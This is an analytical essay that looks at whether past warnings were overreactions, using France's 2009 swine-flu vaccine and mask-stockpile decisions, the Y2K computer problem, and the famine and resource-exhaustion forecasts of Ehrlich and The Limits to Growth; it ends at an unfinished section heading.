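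Early reports from Mexico and Argentina had suggested a pandemic at least as bad as the one in 1957, which makes the June declaration look reasonable. The pandemic was then mild in New Zealand during its winter, from June to August, before France began mass vaccination. Stöhr thought WHO had failed to read such signs from the southern hemisphere. But the signs conflicted, since several countries in the Americas turned out to have had almost 20 times New Zealand's death rate. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's special adviser on pandemic influenza, said he would rather see a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine than a severe one with too little.

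### The minister and the masks

France had prepared more thoroughly than most countries. From 2005 it stockpiled masks against H5N1 bird flu, a far deadlier virus for which there was then no vaccine. It aimed for a billion surgical masks, mainly for the sick and the people around them, and a billion FFP2 masks, which filter the air the wearer breathes in, for health workers and others in exposed jobs. Planners assumed that 25% to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would get a box of 50 surgical masks.

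France's stock held about 1.7 billion masks in 2009 but only 100 million usable ones at the end of 2019, according to *Évaluation des politiques publiques face aux grandes pandémies* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a French Senate inquiry into the response to Covid-19. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, puts the earlier figure at 2.2 billion because she counts 500 million masks that she added at the end of the H1N1 pandemic. About 700 million of the 2.2 billion were FFP2 masks, though press reports sometimes describe them all as surgical masks.

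Bachelot took most of the blame for the unused vaccines. According to The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic*, critics accused her of squandering €1 billion, and both houses of parliament and the state auditor held inquiries. When she testified to the lower house, a deputy recalled that police had also questioned senior officials who had worked for her, though nothing came of it (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot, ancienne ministre de la santé*, 2020).

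Roselyne Bachelot left the health ministry in November 2010 and politics in 2012. The Irish Times described her political career as destroyed, but she returned to government as culture minister in July 2020. She told Le Monde that after what had happened to her, "politicians said it was riskier to do too much than too little". She was more careful under oath, saying she could understand why the attacks had frightened some of her successors, but that it was for them to explain whether money had influenced their decisions.

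Didier Houssin, France's director general of health from 2005 to 2011, testified at an Assemblée nationale hearing on 24 June 2020 that the violent criticism of 2010 had played a major role in weakening the country's preparation for pandemics (transcript in *Audition de M. Didier Houssin, ancien directeur général de la Santé*, 2020). He thought officials had deserved congratulations for limiting the number of deaths.

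There is little evidence that France's measures did much to limit the pandemic's harm. The vaccine came too late to affect deaths in 2009, according to Simonsen and colleagues. Mortality was low in most of Europe, even though governments had responded in very different ways. The preparedness paradox is therefore a poor explanation for the mild outcome in France.

Houssin's claim about the criticism deserves more weight, though he was not a neutral witness. He had helped to build the stock, been a target of the criticism, and broken off contact with French decision-makers after 2011. He also gave other reasons for the decline, including doubts about whether masks worked, competition for money and a series of more immediate health emergencies. He said that preparation had already begun to slacken in 2008, a year before swine flu appeared, because the expected bird flu pandemic had not arrived.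 The criticism of 2010 therefore can't have started the decline.

### Why the masks disappeared

The two kinds of mask disappeared for different reasons. FFP2 masks expire after three to five years, so the state had to keep buying them. Its last order, placed in July 2009, arrived in batches until the end of 2011. In July 2011, an expert council advised reserving FFP2 masks for the most exposed workers but also recommended that the state keep a stock.

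In January 2012 Houssin's successor proposed buying no more masks until 2014. He pointed out that about 500 million remained and that health workers had used few in the pandemic. Of 180 million the state had distributed, hospitals and other recipients had kept only 48 million. The minister's office agreed to the pause, but purchases never resumed.

In May 2013, the government's defence and security secretariat reminded employers that they were responsible for protecting their staff, and left them to decide whether to stock masks. Health officials took this to mean that hospitals should buy their own FFP2 masks and that the state no longer needed any. Deroche and colleagues point out that this was not in the document, which was mainly about private employers. The national stock fell from 700 million in 2010 to 700,000 in 2016. Nobody checked whether hospitals had bought enough, and in February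 2020 hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

The 2009 pandemic clearly influenced this decision, but not only by making officials fear criticism. They also treated the low use of masks in a mild pandemic as evidence of how many they would need in future, although it was a poor guide to the needs of a severe one. The 2012 note gave practical reasons for the pause, but officials who were afraid of looking wasteful would probably have given the same reasons.

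Surgical masks last longer, and most of the stock carried no expiry date. France still had 714 million of them at the end of 2017, seven years after the parliamentary inquiries. This is only weak evidence against a sudden loss of will, because keeping old masks takes little political courage. The state bought no new surgical masks between July 2013 and July 2019.

A new European standard for bacterial cleanliness appeared in 2014, but the health directorate did not formally order tests of the old masks until April 2017. The results, received in September 2018, showed that the samples had failed, and officials condemned 613 million masks. Jérôme Salomon, by then director general of health, ordered their destruction and asked for 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if money allowed. He had just learned that 63 million of the remaining masks would expire in 2019, more than the firm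 order would replace.

Salomon's directorate hoped to rely on a smaller stock and on manufacturers who could produce more in an emergency. Only one company answered its enquiry. It could make 8.2 million masks a month after twelve weeks, and France could have 15% of them. The Senate inquiry concluded from emails that the directorate had intervened to remove a reference to the size of the stock from an expert report. Agnès Buzyn, the health minister, first heard about the shortage on 24 January 2020.

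Many of the condemned masks might have been usable. About 360 million had not yet been destroyed when Covid-19 arrived, and Marisol Touraine, a former health minister, told the inquiry that tests in April 2020 had found they filtered almost as well as when they were new.

Salomon took pandemics very seriously, so this doesn't look like a cry-wolf effect in the usual sense. In September 2016 he warned Emmanuel Macron, then preparing to run for president, that France was not ready for a natural disaster that could overwhelm the government. According to the Irish Times, he once had a poster in his office that read "We are all gonna die". Deroche and colleagues found no real basis for his 2018 decision except saving money.

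The criticism of 2010 probably made it easier to stop buying masks. Houssin told the senators that preparation had been more or less abandoned for political as well as financial reasons, because people thought the government had done too much between 2005 and 2009. But the criticism doesn't explain why officials misread the 2013 document, took four years to test the surgical masks or failed to tell their minister. Houssin acknowledged that other countries were also short of equipment in 2020, and not all of them had had a scandal like Bachelot's.

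France eventually ordered about four billion masks, at up to 30 times the normal price. Health workers went without proper protection for weeks while they waited for them.

### Attitudes to vaccination and flu jabs

The French public seems to have lost a lot of confidence in vaccines during the pandemic. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) compared three large telephone surveys of people aged 18 to 75. The share unfavourable to vaccination in general was 8.5% in 2000, 9.6% in 2005 and 38.2% in the survey that ran from October 2009 to June 2010.

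Most of the new opposition was fairly shallow. Half of the opponents in 2010 named the swine flu vaccine specifically. The share of the population who said they opposed all vaccines was about 1.9% in both 2000 and 2010, but because the total number of opponents had grown so much, these people fell from 22% of opponents to 5%. Opposition to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine also stayed at about 0.8% of the population. Parents who disliked vaccination had about four times the odds of other parents of having a child without that vaccine in 2000, but only about one and a half times the odds in 2010.

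The timing doesn't fit a simple cry-wolf effect either. Opposition was already 31% in October 2009, before mass vaccination began and before the pandemic peaked in France. It rose to about 40% in December and January and was back at 31% by June. People had been arguing about the seriousness of the threat and the size of the vaccine order since July 2009, so many had probably turned against the vaccine before they could know how mild the pandemic would be. Some of the rise since 2005 may have come earlier, since there was no survey between that year and October 2009.

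Hostility to vaccination in a survey does not necessarily mean fewer vaccinations, and researchers disagreed about whether seasonal flu vaccination fell after the pandemic. *Influenza vaccination coverage one year after the A(H1N1) influenza pandemic, France, 2010-2011* (2011) reports that a January 2011 telephone survey found no significant fall among health workers, older people and others the government advised to get the vaccine. Caillé-Brillet, Raude and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in influenza vaccination behaviours*, followed 1,451 people and found a moderate fall over two seasons, mainly among those with no special risk from flu.

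Insurance records are better evidence because they show who collected a vaccine from a pharmacy and don't rely on memory. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used a permanent sample of about 800,000 insured people. The table gives the relative change in the share of each group that collected a seasonal flu vaccine. The last column combines the two years.

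| | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 65 and over** | +5% | −12% | −8% |
| **Under 65 with diabetes** | +6% | −19% | −14% |
| **Under 65 with respiratory disease** | +9% | −25% | −18% |
| **Under 65 with heart failure or valve disease** | +9% | −16% | −8% |

Part of the drop in 2010–11 came from vaccination having been unusually high in the pandemic winter, but it fell well below its pre-pandemic level and did not recover in these groups over the next five seasons. Among people aged 65 and over, it fell by about another 2% a year, to 48% in 2015–16. In the United States, by contrast, flu vaccination returned to its usual level after the 1976 campaign ended.

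Verger and colleagues attribute the fall to a long crisis of confidence that began with the pandemic campaign. The sudden drop in 2010–11 supports this explanation. But flu vaccination also declined in the Netherlands, Spain and Canada over roughly the same years, so the French campaign may not explain the whole fall. *Patients' Perception and Knowledge about Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination* reports that coverage among older people later rose from 52% to 59.9% in the first winter flu season after Covid-19 arrived.

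One of the pandemic vaccines, GlaxoSmithKline's Pandemrix, also turned out to have a serious side effect. In August 2010, Finland and Sweden reported that some children and teenagers had developed narcolepsy, a lasting disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly in the daytime, after receiving it. Later studies confirmed a higher risk in several countries, and in July 2011 the European Medicines Agency advised restricting the vaccine's use in people under 20.

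This supports one of Flynn's lesser-known complaints, that governments had bought vaccines based on limited safety data. Poland's health minister, Ewa Kopacz, had refused to buy them, partly because the manufacturers wanted her government to take full responsibility for side effects.

Narcolepsy can't explain the hostile attitudes in the French surveys, because the surveys ended two months before the first reports of it. It may have put some people off the ordinary flu vaccine the following winter, as Guillain-Barré syndrome may have done after 1976. The insurance records can't separate that effect from anger about the campaign or a belief that flu wasn't worth worrying about.

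### Whether officials reacted more than the public

The official reaction was much larger than the public's. Flu vaccination among older people fell by about 8% over two seasons, while the stock of FFP2 masks fell by more than 99% in six years. The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because a mask stock shrinks unless they replace expired masks, whereas the health insurer mails older people a voucher for a free flu vaccine every year. Most of the public had also refused the pandemic vaccine.

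Officials had more reason than citizens to avoid overreacting again. Someone who had an unnecessary flu jab lost a few minutes, but Bachelot and her staff faced several inquiries. A later minister who bought too few masks might never be blamed, because the next pandemic might not come for a decade and a successor would then have to answer for the shortage.

WHO, which had also faced heavy criticism, seemed less timid in 2020. Houssin chaired the committee that advised it on Covid-19. The members were divided on 22 and 23 January and decided to wait, which he later said may have delayed the response by a week. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were about 80 known cases and no deaths outside China. France ordered 30 million FFP2 masks in its first two orders and did not begin ordering on a large scale until March.

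## The year 2000 computer problem

Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing their computers for 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that night, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger had never been large. Hardly anyone investigated whether the spending had been necessary, whereas France's unused vaccines, which cost €365 million, led to several official inquiries a decade later.

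The problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, came from writing years with two digits. Programs calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, so a customer born in 1965 was 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000 instead of 35. Some programs would stop at a negative age, some would refuse to pay the person, and some would drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. According to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a computer scientist who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and denied their parents a family subsidy.

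Storing years as two digits had once made sense because a punched card held only 80 characters, computer storage was expensive, and programmers expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. Some personal computers had a related fault that would reset their clocks to 1980, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Many lifts, factory controllers and other machines also contained chips that kept track of the date.

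### From one article to a worldwide repair

Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM in Canada, noticed the fault in the late 1970s. His manager laughed when he raised it, according to Time. In 1993 the magazine Computerworld published his article "Doomsday 2000", which made him the best-known person warning about the problem. "What we have delivered is a catastrophe," he wrote of his own profession, as quoted in an oral history by Columbia Engineering.

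De Jager's warnings were conditional. *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997) described a world without air traffic, traffic lights or deliveries to shops, but the description began "Unless they are fixed", so a quiet night after a huge repair effort could not prove it wrong. He told Columbia Engineering that he never fixed a line of code himself and only wanted people to test their own systems. His claim was easier to check than most predictions of disaster, since any company could set a computer's clock forward and see what happened.

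Companies were slow to act on the year 2000 problem. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, only 8% had carried out a full audit. By 1997 most audit firms were telling clients to show that their essential systems would work in 2000 if they wanted their accounts approved, and company directors began to take an interest. President Bill Clinton appointed a council under John Koskinen in February 1998 to coordinate the American effort. That December, about 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations, though Koskinen thought perhaps half of them "weren't sure why they were there". The World Bank then paid for an International Y2K Cooperation Center, which passed information between officials in more than 170 countries.

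Programmers could expand every year to four digits, but this meant changing all the connected files and programs too. A cheaper method was to keep two digits and have the program treat 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the problem. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and automated tools later cut that to a few cents.

Nobody knows the total cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a US Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, and also cites estimates of up to $225 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. The often-repeated figure of $500 billion seems to come from a Newsweek journalist.

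By late 1999 the people working most closely on the problem no longer expected a disaster. Since September, the Cooperation Center had been forecasting few serious disruptions, if any. Koskinen told Congress in November that power, telephone and banking networks would keep working, although "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999)). The share of Americans who were concerned also fell, from 56% in December 1998 to 36% the following August (Gallup 1999). De Jager spent midnight on a flight from Chicago to London to show that flying was safe.

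The gloomier official warnings were now about places that had prepared less. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. In a poll on 28 December, 37% of Americans expected major problems at home and 70% expected them abroad (Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*).

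### What went wrong

The table gives examples from Thomas and the Senate committee.

| When | Failure |
|---|---|
| **Late 1980s** | A British supermarket's stock system reportedly rejected tinned meat with a use-by date in 2000 because it read the year as 1900. |
| **1992** | A school in Winona, in the United States, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds, because 92 − 88 = 4. |
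| **December 1999** | Card machines in British shops, which looked four working days ahead, rejected valid cards. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. |
| **1 January 2000** | The Pentagon could not process spy satellite data for two and a half hours, because of a faulty repair. |
| **1 January 2000** | Wind-shear warning systems failed at several large American airports. Staff had restarted them all in just over two hours. |
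| **Early January 2000** | $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, arrived a day late. |
| **January 2000** | A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently 100 years overdue. |
| **From January 2000** | Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. |

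Such lists may overstate the failures. Thomas includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the Senate committee describes the nuclear faults it heard about as minor and outside the safety systems. The committee also says it could not verify each report or be sure that the date had caused every failure. Official reports can also understate the failures. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some there.

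The Down's syndrome error was probably the most harmful of these failures, and one of the least visible, because the software kept running but gave wrong answers. Staff discovered the fault only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies being born with the condition.

### What the tests found

People usually cannot observe a disaster that was prevented, but engineers preparing for 2000 could see some of what would have gone wrong. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler did the same at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About one in ten of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

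These are good reasons to believe the repairs prevented real failures. The engineers saw what each system would do without repairs, which is much better evidence than a forecast. But such a test shows only that a system would fail, not how long it would take to fix or how much harm it would do in the meantime. The Swedish reactor, for example, shut down, which is expensive but safe.

Testing also showed that dangerous faults were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or three or four controllers, had a fault. Kraft still had to find them, because it would have had to stop a production line if it couldn't be sure the food was properly cooked. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips across the economy to fail, and this estimate had frightened people more than any other. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure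 rate of 0.001%, which is two or three thousand times lower.

The Senate committee nevertheless concluded that the spending had been necessary, because in 1998 and early 1999 the threat looked real and doing nothing looked too dangerous. That judgment depends on what people knew at the time, so it could be right even if much of the work turned out to be unnecessary. But the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to act, and Thomas had sold repairs, so both had an interest in thinking the effort worthwhile.

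### The countries and firms that did little

The best-known critic is the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*. He had a stake in the question, having predicted in 1999 that little would happen. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but thinks that most of the money was wasted. He argues that if the danger had been as large as people said, those who ignored it would have suffered. Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing, as did many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries. Few of these countries, firms and schools had serious trouble.

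Quiggin thought most organisations should "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it, as they did with other software bugs. He thinks the evidence for this was available by the middle of 1999. He pointed out in *An echo of Y2K* (2009) that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs, and their accounts did not collapse. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999. Quiggin argued that since nobody had reported a critical failure that year, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

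The argument was a sensible use of early evidence, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If one critical failure had been expected on average in 1999, the chance of seeing none was still more than one in three, and on Gartner's proportions about two more would have been expected in 2000. Accounting programs that look ahead to the next financial year are also weak evidence about machines that read a clock at midnight. Quiggin answered that such machines lose the date whenever someone changes the battery, so a competent designer would not have let them depend on it. The 0.001% figure suggests he was largely right.

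He doesn't think consultants invented the problem, though they profited from it. Managers who argued for waiting could expect little credit if they were right, and blame and perhaps a lawsuit if a system failed. Managers who overspent were safe, because they could credit their own work when nothing went wrong. French ministers after 2010 had the opposite incentive, since they had seen Bachelot face inquiries for buying too much. Both cases suggest that officials try to avoid whichever kind of mistake gets people punished.

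### What the comparison can show

Comparing the prepared with the unprepared is not a fair test of prevention in the case of Y2K, though the method is reasonable in general. The two groups did not face the same danger, and their outcomes were not equally visible. The supposedly unprepared group had also done some preparation and benefited from the other group's work.

Countries that prepared little often had less at risk. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more closely connected than most. Quiggin considers this argument absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and he points out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years. His reply is convincing for rich countries, but less so for places where clerks could still do the work on paper.

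Italy had also done more than its reputation suggests, though it spent perhaps half as much per telephone line as the United States, or less. The Cooperation Center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, as a rough measure of how many computers it had. Italy spent $97 per line and the United States $195. Sweden spent $318, which is evidence against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale. The figures probably understate the gap between Italy and the United States, because the United States had done much of its work before 1999.

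Many late starters caught up in the last two months, when tools were cheap and earlier starters had already found out which equipment was at risk. Some set their machines' clocks back, which kept them running but did not fix the fault. Others had extra staff standing by to run equipment by hand.

People who had not prepared also used software that someone else had repaired. When a supplier corrected a program for a bank in New York, customers in Naples could get the corrected version too, and multinational companies repaired their own plants wherever they were. Quiggin objects that this doesn't fit the official account, in which people had to check enormous numbers of individual devices, and he asks why Australia did not wait and copy Italy. That is a fair question for Australia, but somebody had to test the first power station, and the countries that depended most on computers had the least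 reason to wait.

Small firms had little reason to report a fault they had fixed within hours. In surveys before the date, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, but the public had heard of almost none of them. The Senate committee also lists a report, which it could not verify, of faults at more than 15% of France's small businesses. This evidence weakens the claim that unprepared firms had no failures, but it strengthens Quiggin's case for waiting, because it means that firms could fix most failures quickly and cheaply.

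A good part of his argument holds up despite the replies. The comparison is decent evidence that organisations on average spent more than they needed to, especially small firms and offices whose computers did nothing urgent. If the United States had spent at Italy's rate in 1999 alone, it would have saved about $17 billion. Some of the spending had other benefits, such as replacing worn-out systems. A hospital in Oregon that rehearsed a power cut found that its new MRI scanners were not properly connected to the backup generators.

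The comparison provides much less evidence about critical systems, because hardly anyone left those unrepaired, and no large bank or air traffic service seems to have done so. Quiggin writes that even Italy repaired its critical systems, and only those, so the comparison is between countries that repaired the essentials and countries that tried to repair nearly everything. The clock tests are better evidence about critical systems, and they support the case for repairing them.

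Quiggin proposed repairing critical systems vigorously and watching the rest for problems, so he and the engineers disagree less than it seems. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, he recalls sitting on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and was advised to check even its microwave ovens. An engineer replied that his team had found faults in software for medical laboratories that served millions of patients. Both were probably right about their own workplaces. But the engineer's case shows that fixing on failure works only when somebody notices the failure, and the women who received wrong test results had no way of knowing they were wrong.

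De Jager's conditional warning was therefore sound for many critical systems, and people acted on it. The warnings about Italy and small firms were mostly mistaken. They are easier to judge because they concerned those who had supposedly not acted.

No government seems to have studied the costs and benefits properly. According to Quiggin, Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending was 17 pages long, and the main American report was about 30 pages.

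### How people remember it

By 6 January 2000, some people were calling the scare a conspiracy by computer consultants, and a New Zealand columnist was answering them (Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*). The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, made fun of the complaint with a story about Hamelin just before the year 1000. The town pays "rat preventers" a great deal, no rats appear, and the city fathers summon the preventers to explain the expense.

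When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024 to choose between two descriptions of Y2K, 68% chose an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and 14% chose a serious problem that was effectively managed. In a Gallup poll four days before 1 January 2000, 59% of Americans had called the warnings a necessary precaution, and 38% had called them an unnecessary overreaction.

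The two polls asked different questions of different people, so they can't show exactly how far opinion moved. People's memories of their own concern may also have changed. Only 32% of YouGov's respondents recalled having been concerned, compared with the 56% who told Gallup they were in December 1998, although some of YouGov's respondents had been small children at the time. Despite the harsh verdict, more people approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

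This is only partly the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a danger seem imaginary. Some of the 68% may have overlooked the repairs. Others may have concluded, as Quiggin did, that too much was spent on too many harmless machines, which is a defensible view. The poll doesn't show how many people were in each group.

It also doesn't measure how people respond to new warnings. Thomas says that people often cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other dangers, such as climate change, but he gives no figures. No survey or experiment seems to have tested whether people who remember Y2K as a hoax take later warnings about technology less seriously. The claim that Y2K made such warnings less credible is therefore a guess. It has less support than the claim that the 1976 vaccination campaign damaged trust in vaccines, which researchers can at least check against vaccination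 records.

Specialists may have drawn the opposite lesson to the public's. Many computers store the time as a count of seconds that will become too large for its storage space in 2038, after which they will misread the date. The Senate committee expected Y2K to make technical staff less likely to be unprepared for that problem. One programmer who replied to Quiggin's post was already modifying the systems he worked on, 14 years ahead.

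## Predictions of famine and resource exhaustion since 1968

Nobody could test a forecast of world famine or exhausted mines in advance, whereas engineers preparing for the year 2000 could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. The two best-known books on these subjects are *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*. *The Population Bomb* contained a definite forecast that failed, but most of the failed forecasts that people attribute to *The Limits to Growth* aren't in it. Critics usually treat the two books as the same mistake.

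### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" regardless of any emergency programmes. He added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to The Conversation.

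He reasoned that populations in poor countries were doubling every 20 to 35 years, while farmers had little good land left to plough. In 1966 the world had gained 70 million people with no matching increase in food. He thought the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

The book also contains three scenarios, two of which end in nuclear war. Ehrlich called them "just possibilities, not predictions", but he stated the famine forecast on the first page without qualification. Even his most cheerful scenario assumed that as many as half a billion people would starve, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

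Ehrlich quoted another expert, Raymond Ewell, as saying that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and people often attribute the words to Ehrlich himself. Ehrlich did agree, and wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

Famines in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people in total, around 2% of the lowest figure that the predicted "hundreds of millions" could mean. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to under 10 by 1990. The average food supply rose from about 2,300 calories per person a day to about 2,900 half a century later.

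The famines that did occur fit his theory poorly. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years on either side. People starved because floods had put them out of work while the price of rice soared.

### What *The Limits to Growth* said

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) reported on a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, officials and business people. The model linked population, food, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. The book concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. Meadows and colleagues thought people could still avoid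 this by changing course.

*The Limits to Growth* said that its graphs were "not exact predictions". It compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing where or when.

Most of the dates that critics quote come from a table of mineral reserves. If known reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, they will last

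ln(rs + 1)/r years

*The Limits to Growth* calculated that oil reserves would last 31 years at constant use, or about 20 years if use grew by 3.9% a year. With the same growth and reserves five times as large, they would last 50 years.

| | Years left, constant use | Years left, growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves | Date critics quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold** | 11 | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
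| **Zinc** | 23 | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| **Oil** | 31 | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| **Copper** | 36 | 21 | 48 | 1993 |

The critics got their dates by adding the second column of figures in the table to 1972. Resilience's *Cassandra's curse* traces the popularity of these dates to a 1989 attack by Ronald Bailey, then science editor of Forbes, who had revived a point that economists made in the New York Times in 1972. By 1993, according to *Cassandra's Legacy* (2011), Bailey was saying that every prediction had failed. But Meadows and colleagues had warned beside the table that real availability would depend on much more complicated factors, including prices, new mining technology and substitutes.

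Even so, the table was a poor guide. Known reserves are only what companies have found and can mine at a profit, and companies keep looking. The later dates have also passed for all four resources, and the world has not run out of any of them.

Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, answered its critics in a 1995 column, which her institute's site reposted as Meadows (2012). She quoted a journalist who said the book had projected the end of oil by the 1990s, and the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, which said it had predicted that modern society would perish by the 1980s. She replied that the book made "no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements.

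She was right about those two claims, but "if, then" statements can also be poor warnings. *The Limits to Growth* said there would be a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. Instead, farmers got far more food from each hectare, and population growth slowed. The statement was never false, but it was of little use as a warning because its condition was so unlikely to hold for thirty years.

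Economists immediately objected that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to use substitutes (Jacobs and Likaj, 2022). The MIT team had already included prices and substitutes in a separate model of chromium, in which the metal lasted 125 years, compared with 95 in a simple calculation. But their world model treated all non-renewable resources as one, so it could barely represent replacing a scarce metal with a plentiful one.

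Turner (2008) compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the world had followed the "standard run", in which nobody changes course, fairly closely. But the standard run shows growth until well after 2000, so a good match up to then is only weak evidence of whether a collapse will follow. The book's main warning covers the period to 2072, so it cannot yet be judged a false alarm or a success.

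### Five metals and a thousand dollars

The economist Julian Simon thought shortages were temporary, because high prices encourage people to find more of a material, use less of it or replace it. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and the physicists John Holdren and John Harte accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period.

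The bet covered $200 worth of each metal, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. Simon took the larger risk because his possible losses had no limit, while Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000.

By 1990 the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, and all five metals were cheaper in real terms. The $1,000 basket was worth $423.93, so in October Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

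Simon was also lucky in the decade the bet covered. Prices in 1980 were high after years of booming demand and oil shocks, and in 1985 an international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet over other periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, when China was buying enormous amounts of metal, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

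Simon's defenders reply that metals have not risen in real price over the long run, and that people now work fewer hours to buy them. Both sides can be right, because a few steep price falls can cancel many smaller rises.

So the bet was weak evidence about whether resources were running out, and it did not directly test predictions of famine. It still counts against Ehrlich's judgment. He chose the metals himself and set a date for his prediction, which few people who issue warnings do. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends such as rising temperatures and shrinking cropland per person. Simon refused, saying he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare.

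### Prevention or error

Harvests grew after 1968 largely because farmers adopted high-yielding wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation, a change known as the Green Revolution. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. If the famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen because people acted, his warning might be an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a warning look like a false alarm.

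Ehrlich's warning does not deserve credit for averting the famines he predicted, because plant breeders, governments and farmers had started work long before his book appeared in 1968. Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944, the International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966.

He knew about the new crops, which farmers were already growing, but he underestimated them. He wrote in the book that they could at least double yields under good conditions and were the most promising way to make the famines smaller. Without population control, however, he thought they could only "delay the day of reckoning."

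If crash programmes did prevent the famines, Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no such programme could. Peter de Jager, by contrast, had made his warning about the year 2000 conditional.

Following some of his advice could even have made the forecast come true. He endorsed a proposal by William and Paul Paddock to triage hungry countries and send no more food to those beyond saving. The Paddocks thought India was probably one of them.

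An older, more general warning, that food would run short unless yields rose, has a better claim to have prevented famine. Fear of hunger had led the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for crop research, and the failed harvests of 1965 and 1966 persuaded Indian officials to risk using foreign seed. USC Dornsife similarly argues that expecting oil to become scarce encourages inventors to find alternatives such as electric cars. That seems plausible, though inventors need only expect higher prices, not a catastrophe.

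Birth rates fell too. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children* (James, 2026). The decline eased the pressure on food in later decades but can't explain why there was no mass famine in the 1970s. Ehrlich wrote that even drastic population control would take decades to work.

### Coercive population control

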